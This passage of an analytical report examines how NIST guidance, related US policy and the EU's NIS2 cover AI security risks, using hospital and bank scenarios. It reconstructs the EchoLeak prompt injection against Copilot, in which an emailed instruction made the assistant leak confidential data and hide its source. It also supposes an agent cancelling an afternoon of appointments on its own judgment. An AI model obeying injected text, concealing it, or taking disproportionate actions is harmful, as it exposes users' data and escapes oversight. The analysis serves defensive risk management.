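The sixth risk is that employees enter confidential data into unapproved AI tools, which can happen without any attacker. A nurse might paste a patient's history into a public chatbot for a summary, sending the data to a company the hospital has no contract with. Salahuddin and colleagues report that the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants against entering sensitive data into such tools in 2023, after many had adopted them. They also cite a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms.

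Security frameworks have long dealt with unapproved software and websites. A hospital that follows the CSF lists the outside services it uses, trains its staff and monitors how they use technology, and AC-20 requires rules for using external systems. With these measures, the hospital can detect and block visits to well-known chatbots from its computers. The measures work less well when a nurse uses a personal phone, or when a supplier adds an AI feature to a program the hospital has already approved. In the second case, the inventory still lists one approved program, but that program may now send data to another company.

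### Harms without a matching control

Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures, such as inaccuracy, that occur without an attacker. The CSF and SP 800-53 also address accidents such as fires and operator errors, but they do little about a model that gives bad answers in normal operation.

SI-15, the nearest control for invented answers, requires an organisation to check that a program's output is consistent with the expected content. The hospital could use it to reject an appointment at a clinic that does not exist. A law firm could check each citation against a database of cases, but that would not catch a real case whose ruling the model misstated, and a filter would have to be more accurate about the law than the model to catch every such error.

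Bias is further outside the frameworks' scope. Neither contains an outcome or control on treating groups of people equally, so an auditor could approve an employer's biased screening model without comparing how often it rejects applicants from different ethnic groups.

Security controls do more about uninstructed actions, because they can limit an agent's permissions and record what it does. But if the hospital's agent cancels a whole afternoon's appointments to make room for one urgent patient, it has used only a permission it needs for its work, which is to cancel bookings. Neither framework has a control for judging whether a permitted action made sense in the circumstances. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA comes closer, because it advises monitoring agents for unexpected activity. However, it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and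 it says only that its practices "may also apply" to those that deploy them.

### EchoLeak through the six CSF functions

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email together with internal documents and followed the instructions. Its answer included a reference to an outside address containing confidential details, and the employee's software contacted that address automatically, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May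 and reported no known attacks on customers.

Suppose the hospital used Copilot at the time. Under the govern function, it would have decided whether Copilot's benefits justified its risks and what to require from Microsoft. It could have adopted a policy against mixing outside email with internal files, as Reddy and Gujral recommend. Under GV.SC-05, it could have asked Microsoft for prompt notice of vulnerabilities, though a single hospital has little power to negotiate.

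The identify function includes mapping data flows (ID.AM-03). A good map would have shown that Copilot handled both outside email and confidential documents, which was a warning sign even to someone who did not know about EchoLeak. A vulnerability scanner would probably have missed the flaw itself, because scanners usually compare installed software versions with published CVE records. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists EchoLeak as affecting only a hosted service, so the hospital had no version to check, and the record was published on 11 June, after the fix.

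Once it appeared, the hospital would have found two severity scores. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The lower score assumes that the damage stays within the vulnerable component and affects only confidentiality, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*. The CVSS formula gives 9.3 if the flaw also affects other components and slightly reduces integrity. An attacker who controls Copilot's instructions can reach files belonging to other programs, and analysts can reasonably differ on whether those files are part of the same component.

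Automatic predictions of exploitation also fit hosted AI services poorly. On 16 November 2026, the GCVE record listed an estimated 7.2% chance that someone would exploit the flaw within 30 days, higher than for 94% of scored vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had fixed the service 18 months earlier.

Under the protect function, least privilege would have limited the loss but not stopped the attack, because Copilot stayed within its permissions. Copilot could read whatever the employee could, so an employee with access to fewer files had less to leak. Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences in a table and judge that four would have prevented the automatic leak. Three of these restrict the outside addresses that the employee's software can contact, and the fourth has a person approve the use of outside content. In the table, they rate separating untrusted text from other text as insufficient,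 although they suggest elsewhere that it could have blocked the attack. The ratings are expert judgement, since Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments.

The comparison favours boundary protection (SC-07), a control much older than language models. Microsoft already used a form of it, a list of addresses from which Copilot's interface could load content. The attack went through a Microsoft service on that list, and the service then contacted the attacker's server. Microsoft had the right kind of control, but the list was too permissive, and an audit that only confirmed the list existed would have missed the problem.

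The hospital would have had trouble detecting the leak. The email told Copilot not to mention it, so nothing in the answer showed the email's influence, and the traffic went to a Microsoft address that security staff would normally trust. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, the stolen data left from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that this traffic might not appear in the customer's monitoring. DE.CM-06, the CSF outcome on monitoring service providers' activities, applies to both cases, but a customer can monitor only what the provider lets it see.

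The respond function calls for containing and removing the threat. Only Microsoft could correct the service, and the full fix came about four months after the report. If criminals had found the flaw first, the hospital could have turned Copilot off, but only if someone had told it about the danger. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, and updating SP 800-61, its incident response guide.

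Recovery normally means restoring damaged systems and confirming that they work. EchoLeak would have left nothing to restore, and the hospital could not have retrieved files that an attacker had copied. The hospital also had little reason to believe that similar attacks would now fail. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier prompt injection flaw in Copilot, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. That attack also began with an email, but the user had to click a link. After EchoLeak, STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) recorded another Copilot flaw that could disclose information, with a score of 9.3. It is classed as command injection, as EchoLeak is in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) records a further information leak in January 2026.

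### Studies that measure coverage

Two studies have tried to measure how well frameworks cover AI risks, but their main results are weaker than they look. Madhavan and colleagues report that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, but they did not get this figure by listing the known risks of AI and checking how many the framework covered.

Five researchers read three documents line by line between May 2023 and May 2024: the NIST framework, a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They recorded a "concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security, and rated each for likelihood and severity. They found 136 concerns, 78 of them in the NIST framework, and agreed closely on where they were. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection of the concerns, and the researchers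 dropped the ones the experts rejected.

The researchers rated 69.23% of the 78 NIST concerns high or extremely high. This percentage measures how serious they considered the faults they found, so a framework with a single serious fault would score 100%, while one with 50 serious and 50 minor faults would score 50%. Finding more minor faults could also lower the percentage without making the document any safer.

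The figure does not match the paper's own counts either. A score of 69.23% requires 54 serious concerns out of 78, but the detailed evaluation lists 49 (19 extremely high and 30 high), or 62.8%. The discussion section gives 56.41%, which corresponds to 44 concerns. One table also swaps the counts for the NIST framework and ALTAI.

Another measure in the study contains no information about the frameworks' quality. The researchers divided each framework's total risk score among the causes of the concerns, such as unclear instructions, and reported the average share per cause, which was 0.25 for the NIST framework and the UK toolkit and 0.33 for ALTAI. Because the shares always add up to one, their average depends only on the number of causes. ALTAI scored higher because its concerns fell under three causes instead of four.

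The risk scores are the product of likelihood, rated from 1 to 5, and severity, rated from 1 to 4. A frequent event with negligible consequences therefore scores 5, higher than an unlikely catastrophe, which scores 4. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which adds up similar products, cautions that such totals are heuristic summaries and not calibrated measures of real risk.

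The individual concerns are more useful than the percentages. The researchers note that the NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and to regular tracking without giving a frequency. NIST deliberately leaves such choices to the organisation because the framework covers uses as different as film recommendations and medical devices. But a company that treats it as a security standard, as the researchers say many do, could set very lax limits and still believe it had followed the guidance. Madhavan and colleagues accept that the documents had other purposes and criticise the reliance on them as security standards.

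In a July 2026 study, Salahuddin and colleagues start from a list of problems rather than from the frameworks, which is a better way to measure coverage. They identify ten causes of failure in government organisations and rate five frameworks, including the CSF, ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, on each. "Full" means explicit operational controls or accountability structures, "partial" means general guidance that needs substantial adaptation, and "none" means no relevant provision. Of the 50 ratings, six are full, 23 partial and 21 none. The CSF is rated full for supply chain risk, partial for five causes and none for four.

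The ten causes are mostly institutional, such as understaffed security teams and slow policymaking. Only supply chain exposure and unapproved AI tools correspond directly to any of the six risks above, so the ratings don't measure how well the frameworks deal with poisoning, prompt injection or stolen weights. The ratings are also based on the researchers' reading of the documents, and testing by outside experts is planned for a later stage of the research.

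Some of the references behind the ratings are wrong. To justify the CSF's full rating for supply chains, the study cites SC.AS-01 and SC.AS-02, which do not exist in CSF 2.0, and RS.MA-04, which concerns escalating incidents. The CSF's actual supply chain outcomes, GV.SC-01 to GV.SC-10, are fairly detailed, so it arguably still deserves the rating. The study also attributes GV.OC-04, a CSF code, to the AI Risk Management Framework and lists "Explain" as one of that framework's functions. The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage (*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, 2024).

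A more consequential error is the finding that no framework addresses unapproved AI tools. All five receive "none" for this, yet the CSF includes outcomes on listing outside services, preventing unauthorised software and monitoring how staff use technology. These outcomes don't mention AI, but under the study's own definitions, general guidance that needs adapting should count as partial. A hospital whose staff paste records into chatbots could therefore begin by adding AI services to its existing inventory and monitoring, instead of needing a new framework.

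## How NIST is adding AI to its security guidance

NIST is adding AI to its guidance through two kinds of document, profiles and overlays. A profile explains how the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) apply in one setting, such as AI, and which to prioritize. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to one type of system. A hospital's managers might use the profile to decide that the data handled by an AI booking agent needs attention this year, and its engineers might use an overlay to decide what the agent's account can access.

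NIST did not write a separate security framework for AI. *Cybersecurity and AI*, a post by Victoria Pillitteri, who leads the team that writes NIST's risk guidance for federal agencies, explains why. Agencies and companies had asked NIST "not to reinvent the wheel". AI systems need many of the same controls as other software, and Pillitteri saw no need to repeat them. Many organisations also use AI without developing it, so a single document for everyone would make them read advice meant for developers.

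NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* reports that security managers were worried about AI but were already busy with daily operations and wanted help setting priorities. It also says that security staff and AI staff have little training in common and use different terms. A profile written in the CSF's vocabulary suits security staff, but AI developers still have to learn that vocabulary.

This approach assumes that AI requires fairly few changes to security controls. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, slides from September 2025, the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar" to those for any software. The assumption works well for stolen weights and malicious libraries, but less well for prompt injection, where nobody knows how to patch the main weakness.

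### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) on 16 December 2025, after a public workshop and three working sessions. The draft has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers. "Defend" covers using AI for security work, such as sorting through thousands of alerts. "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI, which matters even to a clinic that has no AI of its own.

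The draft's tables run to about 70 pages and cover all 106 subcategories of the CSF. They give each subcategory a proposed priority in each focus area, for a total of 318 ratings. A rating of 1 means high priority, 2 means moderate and 3 means "foundational". Megas and colleagues stress that foundational does not mean low priority, and that organisations should consider every subcategory. They call the ratings subjective because the ratings are based on expert judgement and observations from the field. An organisation such as a hospital can change any rating to suit its circumstances.

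In the CSF, subcategory ID.AM-07 covers keeping inventories of data and metadata (information about the data, such as its source and date). The draft profile gives it priority 1 under Secure and adds advice specific to AI. It says organisations should record where training data came from and any conditions attached to it, such as consent or a usage agreement. They should also take extra care with data from outside and treat unexplained changes as a possible sign of poisoning.

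Megas and colleagues also suggest recording changes that a program makes to the data in memory during training. Suppose a bank's programmers have the training program copy each example of fraud ten times, because fraud is rare and the detector would otherwise have too few examples to learn from. The stored file does not contain the copies, so if the detector later malfunctions, an investigator who examines only the file will see different data from what the model was trained on.

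Under Defend, ID.AM-07 also has priority 1, because AI tools can help find and label an organisation's data. Under Thwart, it has priority 3 and comes with no special advice. A bank could act on the Secure column by adding fields to an inventory it already keeps. Those fields would not expose criminals who poison the data with genuine payments, because the records of those payments are accurate.

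For other subcategories, the draft adds nothing specific to AI. One example is GV.OC-01, which calls for an organisation to understand its mission and use it to inform how it manages cybersecurity risk. The draft gives it priority 3 in all three focus areas, each time with the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Megas and colleagues use this phrase where they found no considerations unique to AI and think the existing security programme is sufficient. This seems right for GV.OC-01, since a hospital's mission, for example, does not change when it starts using a booking agent.

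The same phrase also appears beside some high priorities, such as ID.RA-06, on choosing and tracking responses to risks, which has priority 1 under Thwart. Megas and colleagues explain that AI raises the risk to every organisation and makes attacks easier to carry out, but that the controls for this subcategory remain the same. The rating therefore means that a hospital should do the ordinary work sooner. This is useful if the hospital already has a security programme, as the draft assumes. A small clinic without one would have to look elsewhere for the standard practices.

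### What the scope sentence means for safety

The draft covers only cybersecurity: "Considerations beyond cybersecurity are outside the scope of the Cyber AI Profile." On a strict reading, the profile does not apply if the hospital's agent misreads a genuine letter and cancels the wrong patient's operation, because nobody has attacked the system. The profile also adds no subcategories to the CSF, which has none on treating groups of people equally.

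The draft does not keep strictly to this limit. Under GV.OC-05, which has priority 1 in the Secure column, users need to understand how an AI system makes decisions, how to recognise its mistakes and what to do about them. A clerk with that training might notice the wrong cancellation in time. Under ID.AM-08, organisations should maintain the quality of their data so that automated decisions do not spread errors. ID.RA-04 lists concept drift among "new attack vectors", although concept drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, can happen without an attacker.

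These passages cover errors because errors can disrupt the work of an organisation that depends on AI. They are less helpful to the people an error harms. GV.RM-02, for example, advises organisations to include AI risks in their formal statements of how much risk they accept. A hospital could use it to set a limit on wrongly cancelled operations. But if the hospital set no limit, an assessor would struggle to call this a gap, because the hospital could point to the scope sentence.

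One reason to keep the profile narrow is that security staff can use it without becoming experts in medical error or employment discrimination. Another is that NIST already has a document for wider harms, the AI Risk Management Framework. However, the draft does not yet connect the two documents. Megas and colleagues left the framework out of their references because NIST was revising it, and they plan to include it in a later version. Until then, an organisation that wants to cover both security and safety has to match the documents itself.

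### Attacks that use AI

Thwart covers attacks that use AI, whereas AI security is usually concerned with protecting AI systems. Megas and colleagues say these attacks differ from others in their speed and scale, how easy they are to launch, and their ability to adapt. For example, an attacker can use AI to write a convincing email based on public data about a hospital's finance director, or to imitate the director's voice. AI can also produce malware (malicious software) that antivirus programs do not recognise, and AI agents can carry out several stages of a break-in by themselves.

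The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined such attacks in *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026). The report draws on published research, agency documents, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. It concludes that AI has mainly increased the reach and impact of traditional attacks. Two of its examples, both from industry reports, have different implications for the profile.

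In the first, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone). Well-known controls would have stopped this attack, or at least made it much harder, which supports NIST's view that standard practices apply.

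The second example, from June 2026, fits that view less well. Attackers built a laboratory in which AI agents tested malicious code against different security products. The agents searched security research for new techniques, matched them to known cybersecurity frameworks, tried them in test environments and reported the results. A hospital with an up-to-date antivirus program could still miss malware that the attackers had already tested against that program, so it would need other ways to detect intruders, such as monitoring for unusual behaviour.

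The draft adapts some ordinary practices to this threat. Under ID.RA-01, organisations may need to find and fix vulnerabilities faster than their earlier policies required, and under ID.RA-03 they should update staff training to cover AI-generated messages, audio and video. Neither entry includes a number, so a hospital that allows 30 days for urgent fixes can learn from the draft that this may be too long, but not whether to aim for ten days or one.

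GAO also found problems with using AI for defence. There are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI performs in attack or defence, and the experts listed outdated frameworks as another obstacle. The lack of criteria makes it harder to follow the Defend column's advice to make sure that AI defences are mature enough before deploying them. A hospital may have little evidence of that maturity besides the vendor's own tests.

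GAO sets out 16 policy options and does not choose between them. One is to apply basic security practices better, and another is to harmonise cybersecurity requirements. Two others would limit the damage if a defensive AI system fails, by requiring a person to authorise its consequential actions and by keeping a rule-based alternative or manual procedure ready. Under ID.RA-06, the profile similarly advises organisations to decide in advance when to switch off an AI system's autonomy. For example, if a hospital's defensive agent starts disconnecting uninfected computers by mistake, the hospital needs to know who can stop it before it disconnects those in the operating theatres.

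### The response to the draft

NIST discussed the draft at a second workshop on 14 January 2026 and accepted written comments until the end of that month. NIST reports that it received more than 1,400 comments in 144 submissions, and that over half concerned the technical advice on particular subcategories. Commenters wanted NIST to explain what "standard cybersecurity practices apply" means and to adjust some of the priorities. They also asked for a sortable format for the draft's tables, which fill 70 pages.

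Participants at the workshop supported the project. According to NIST, they asked for use cases and more examples involving AI agents, but also asked NIST not to be too specific, because detailed advice would soon be out of date. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August, lists the profile's stability over time among the main themes, along with governance, AI attack surfaces and the need for consistent terms. It is hard to provide both detail and stability, but once the overlays exist, NIST can partly do so by keeping the profile general and using the overlays for details that it revises more often.

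Participants also had trouble testing AI systems and disagreed about who should be accountable for the security of an AI system's results. Better drafting would not solve either problem. Some organisations have set up committees with members from several departments, and others have appointed a chief AI officer. Participants thought the profile was on track to give different industries a common vocabulary, but the government has since changed its term from "AI" to "SI", so they have another term to reconcile.

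NIST held three more online working sessions in April and May 2026. Its project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST plans to publish an initial public draft next, then hold another workshop and possibly release a second public draft before the final version. Organisations can use the preliminary draft in the meantime, but Megas and colleagues warned that it could change significantly.

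### The control overlays

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the five use cases that the overlays cover. The project's abbreviation has since changed from COSAiS to COSIS. The table gives the planned NIST volume and an example for each use case.

| Use case | Planned volume | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using predictive AI | IR 8605A | A bank's fraud detector |
| Using generative AI | IR 8605B | An assistant that summarises referral letters |
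| Developing AI | IR 8605C | The company that trains the model behind the assistant |
| Using a single agent | IR 8605D | The hospital's booking agent |
| Using several agents together | IR 8605D | A booking agent that passes work to a billing agent |

An organisation can combine overlays. The hospital might use the generative AI overlay for the language model in its booking agent and the agent overlay for the calendar and email tools.

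In January 2026, NIST released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which uses past data to make forecasts or classifications (NIST, 2026). The outline has two scenarios. In one, a company analyses sensor readings to predict when equipment will fail. In the other, an employer scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening.

NIST builds an overlay in three steps. It matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, works out which of those controls an organisation should already have, and adapts the controls to the use case. For the second step, NIST assumes the organisation follows the "moderate" baseline, the set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic damage. It has said it may revise this assumption.

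The taxonomy focuses on attacks, so it leaves out safety failures that occur without an attacker. NIST also describes the overlays as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability. The overlays will therefore include controls against invented answers or unfair decisions mainly when those controls also help against an attack.

### One control before and after

Control RA-05 requires organisations to scan their systems for vulnerabilities. SP 800-53 leaves the frequency of these scans blank, and the outline proposes how to fill it in.

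| | SP 800-53 | Outline for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| When to scan | At a frequency the organisation sets, at random under a process it defines, or both | When the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment |
| What the added discussion covers | No AI-specific advice | Machine learning frameworks, frequently updated libraries, changing computing resources and model files |

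The pipeline is the series of programs that prepare the data and train the model. Suppose the bank has filled the blank with "every 90 days". It scans on 1 March, then retrains its fraud detector on 5 March with a new version of a machine learning library. If that version contains a known flaw, the bank may not find it until the end of May. Under the overlay, the bank would scan again after retraining and should find the flaw within days.

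This is an improvement, but the bank still decides what counts as a significant change. That may be hard to judge because minor configuration changes can significantly alter how a model behaves, as the outline notes in its advice on another control, CM-04. Scanning also finds known software flaws more readily than flaws a model has learned.

NIST worked out 11 controls in the outline as examples. It did not change the wording of any requirement, and it filled in a blank only for RA-05. It wrote new discussion, the explanatory text that accompanies a control, for all 11. The discussion for AC-06, on least privilege, clarifies that the control applies to AI agents and other software as well as people. It also suggests separate accounts for the programs that train, run and monitor a model, each limited to the data and computing resources it needs.

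The choice of controls may matter more than the new text. Six of the 11 are not in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that adopted the overlay would take on work it could otherwise skip. One of the six, SC-07(10), covers preventing data from leaving a system. In its discussion of this control, NIST suggests testing whether an attacker can extract training data by feeding a model carefully chosen inputs. NIST lists 48 further controls for possible inclusion, among them output filtering and fail-safe procedures.

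Some safety concerns enter the guidance this way. Under CM-04, organisations should analyse the effects of a change before making it, and the new discussion mentions bias and loss of accuracy as possible effects. An employer that adjusts its CV screening model would therefore have a reason to check whether the change disadvantages an ethnic group, but less reason to check a model that was biased from the start and has not been changed.

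The recruitment scenario could even hide such a bias. In NIST's description, the employer updates the model after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. It never interviews the people the model rejects, so it would not learn that some of them would have done well. SA-15(01), another of the 11, could help because NIST does not expect organisations to deploy a model that fails their own quality measures. An employer could make equal error rates one of those measures, but NIST discusses the control in terms of reliability and resistance to known attacks.

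The project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the date to between April and June 2026, but the project page listed no public draft when NIST updated it on 20 October. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The volume on agents is planned last, although agents were among the subjects workshop participants most wanted help with.

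### Secure development of models

NIST's advice for companies that build models is further along. In July 2024, NIST finalized *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), usually called SP 800-218A. It adapts an older NIST framework for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities, and covers companies that train models, build products on them, or buy those products.

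Much of the advice extends existing practices to the parts of an AI system that ordinary software lacks. Software developers already keep their source code in protected storage, where they control who can read or change it. Booth and colleagues recommend storing model weights the same way, along with reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that some practices do not transfer well to AI models. Developers can track each version of ordinary source code and rebuild the same program from it, but a model's weights exist only after training, and developers cannot fully track the data collection and processing that shaped them. They advise developers to follow the usual practices where they work, get as close as possible elsewhere, and document what they could not cover. A hospital choosing between suppliers could ask each for that record.

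SP 800-218A covers a model's development up to its integration into other software, but not its operation afterwards. The hospital could use it to ask a supplier about training data, but not to decide which letters its agent may read. Like the Cyber AI Profile, it covers only cybersecurity risk, which Booth and colleagues call a limitation.

NIST wrote SP 800-218A to comply with an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but NIST has kept the document and plans to draw on it for the overlays.

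### What binds federal agencies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives several agencies 30 or 60 days to act. Agencies responsible for military, national security and civilian systems must prioritize defending them. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The cybersecurity agency CISA must help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

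The order also provides for secret tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system.

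The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this arrangement will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for the new work. The report describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. The limited scope of NIST's documents is consistent with that shift, although NIST had already restricted SP 800-218A to cybersecurity under the earlier order.

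Eight days after the order, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the directive to AI, because people are now finding more vulnerabilities and attackers are exploiting them sooner. The directive makes part of the Thwart advice compulsory for the agencies it covers.

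According to ExecutiveGov, the urgency of a fix depends on four factors: whether the public can reach the system, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of those that attackers have already exploited, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. A flaw in the public booking website of a federal veterans' hospital could be urgent on all four counts. The directive is less useful for a weakness that a model has learned, because there may be no security update to install.

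The table sets out whom each document binds.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | No one |
| Control overlays | Outline of one overlay | No one, although agencies must still follow SP 800-53 |
| SP 800-218A | Final | No one outside government; agencies adapt it to their needs |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | The agencies it names; AI developers take part voluntarily |
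| Directive 26-04 | In force | Federal civilian agencies |

The overlays are guidance, even where the controls they build on are mandatory. An agency whose baseline includes RA-05 must scan for vulnerabilities and set how often it does so. NIST does not require it to use the frequency given in the overlay, so an agency could keep scanning its AI systems every 90 days and still comply.

Voluntary guidance can become binding through contracts. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that Directive 26-04 does not apply to federal contractors, but that CISA has told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run or support their systems. Booth and colleagues similarly suggest that AI buyers and developers agree in writing on who is responsible for each practice and how each party will show that it has done its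 part. A private hospital could ask for such an agreement, though a large AI developer might well refuse to change its standard terms for one customer.

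## How NIS2 applies to AI systems

Unlike NIST's guidance on AI, NIS2 is law, but it regulates organisations rather than technologies, so it does not list the AI systems it covers. It applies to a particular system if it binds the organisation that runs or sells the system and that organisation's duties extend to the system. For example, a large hospital that rents a language model is clearly bound, but it is less certain whether the company that built the model is.

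### Who is bound

Whether NIS2 covers an organisation depends on its sector and size. Annex I lists sectors such as energy, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, which includes cloud computing. Annex II adds others, such as food, chemicals and online search engines. Neither annex lists AI developers as a category.

NIS2 normally applies to an organisation in a listed sector only if it is at least medium-sized, meaning it has 50 or more staff, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Organisations in Annex I sectors are essential entities if they are large, meaning they have at least 250 staff, or both a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Most other organisations covered by NIS2 are important entities.

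A utility or hospital that only buys AI keeps its existing status under NIS2. A large hospital, for example, is an essential entity whether or not it uses AI. A law firm that drafts all its contracts with AI stays outside NIS2 because neither annex lists legal services.

Small suppliers can also fall outside NIS2. Suppose a company with 30 staff and a turnover of €4 million sells triage software to 40 hospitals. Even if the software counts as a cloud service, the company is too small to be covered unless an exception applies, such as when a disruption could significantly affect public health. If no exception applies, the hospitals have to manage the risk themselves.

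For financial companies, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) replaces NIS2's rules on risk management, reporting and supervision, so a bank with an AI fraud detector would look to DORA for its security duties.

### Is access to a model a cloud service?

Many AI companies sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its answers. Whether NIS2 binds such a company may depend on whether selling this access counts as providing a "cloud computing service". Under Article 6 of NIS2, such a service must offer a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", with broad remote access and "on-demand administration".

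A model API appears to fit NIS2's definition of a cloud computing service. A hospital's programmer can open an account and start sending requests without speaking to anyone at the AI company. The company runs many customers' requests on the same chips, processes each customer's text separately and assigns more chips when demand rises. The European Union describes cloud services in much the same way in the recitals, which explain the directive's articles. It also counts applications as computing resources, and it treats software as a service (programs that customers use over the internet) as a form of cloud computing.

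Belgium's cybersecurity authority, the CCB, supports a broad reading of "cloud service". Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) NIS2 in Belgium*, updated in January 2026, repeats examples that the European Commission gave in 2020, including Dropbox and the sales software Salesforce. None of the examples is an AI service, but if online file storage and sales software are cloud services, a model API probably is too.

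The argument against is that customers who send and receive text are not administering anything. *When is a cloud also legally a cloud?*, from the German data protection officers' association BvD, divides the definition into six mandatory criteria and stresses that a service must meet all of them to be a cloud service, so being online and easy to scale is not enough.

A related debate concerns the EU's Data Act, which has a similar definition. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that a business paying for a model API by the amount of text processed is in substance buying computing power. The Commission's guidance excludes music streaming because subscribers pay for music, and Gauci thinks the same reasoning probably excludes consumer chatbots, whose users want answers. Business versions of chatbots come closer to a cloud service if customers can manage accounts, set how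 long data is kept and deploy their own adapted models.

Gauci's argument only partly carries over to NIS2. NIS2 does not require the computing resources to be "configurable", as the Data Act does, but it requires on-demand administration rather than just on-demand access. Even so, a metered API is probably a cloud service under NIS2. The recitals describe on-demand administration as customers obtaining capacity, such as server time, without help from the provider's staff, and API customers do this whenever they increase their use. The case for treating consumer chatbots as cloud services is weaker. National authorities can take a position on both, but the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the definition means.

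### Other ways an AI company can be covered

A chatbot that searches the web may bring its provider under NIS2 as an online search engine. *OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS*, an online essay by a non-lawyer, made this argument about the rules that preceded NIS2. Those rules defined a search engine as a service that returns links, and the essay noted that ChatGPT does this when it searches. NIS2 uses a newer definition from another EU regulation, which allows results in any format. The newer definition fits chatbots better because they usually answer in sentences.

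The argument became stronger in August 2026, when the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission called the chatbot a "hybrid service". The decision does not settle ChatGPT's status under NIS2, but the two laws define a search engine in almost the same words, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that ChatGPT is a search engine under one and not the other.

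An AI company can also be a "managed service provider", a category NIS2 lists in Annex I. The CCB applies this term to any business that installs, manages, operates or maintains other organisations' computer systems through assistance or active administration. Its examples include a software developer that remotely helps customers install or maintain its applications. A company that installs a triage model on a hospital's own servers and updates it every month would fit this description, even if it offers no cloud service.

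A developer that only publishes its model's weights for others to download probably fits none of these categories, because it gives nobody remote access to its computers and maintains nothing for the model's users. If a hospital runs such a model itself, the hospital may be the only organisation involved that NIS2 binds.

The category affects how strictly the authorities supervise a company. A large cloud provider is an essential entity, which the authorities can inspect at random and audit regularly. A search engine provider is normally an important entity, and the authorities act only when they have evidence or an indication that it has broken the rules. Whether OpenAI also counts as a cloud provider therefore matters even if ChatGPT is a search engine.

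Whether NIS2 binds an AI company matters for the security of its model weights, because Article 21 covers the systems that an entity uses "for their operations or for the provision of their services". A company bound because of its API or its search function would also have to protect the computers on which it trains and stores unreleased models.

### Why the duty extends to AI systems

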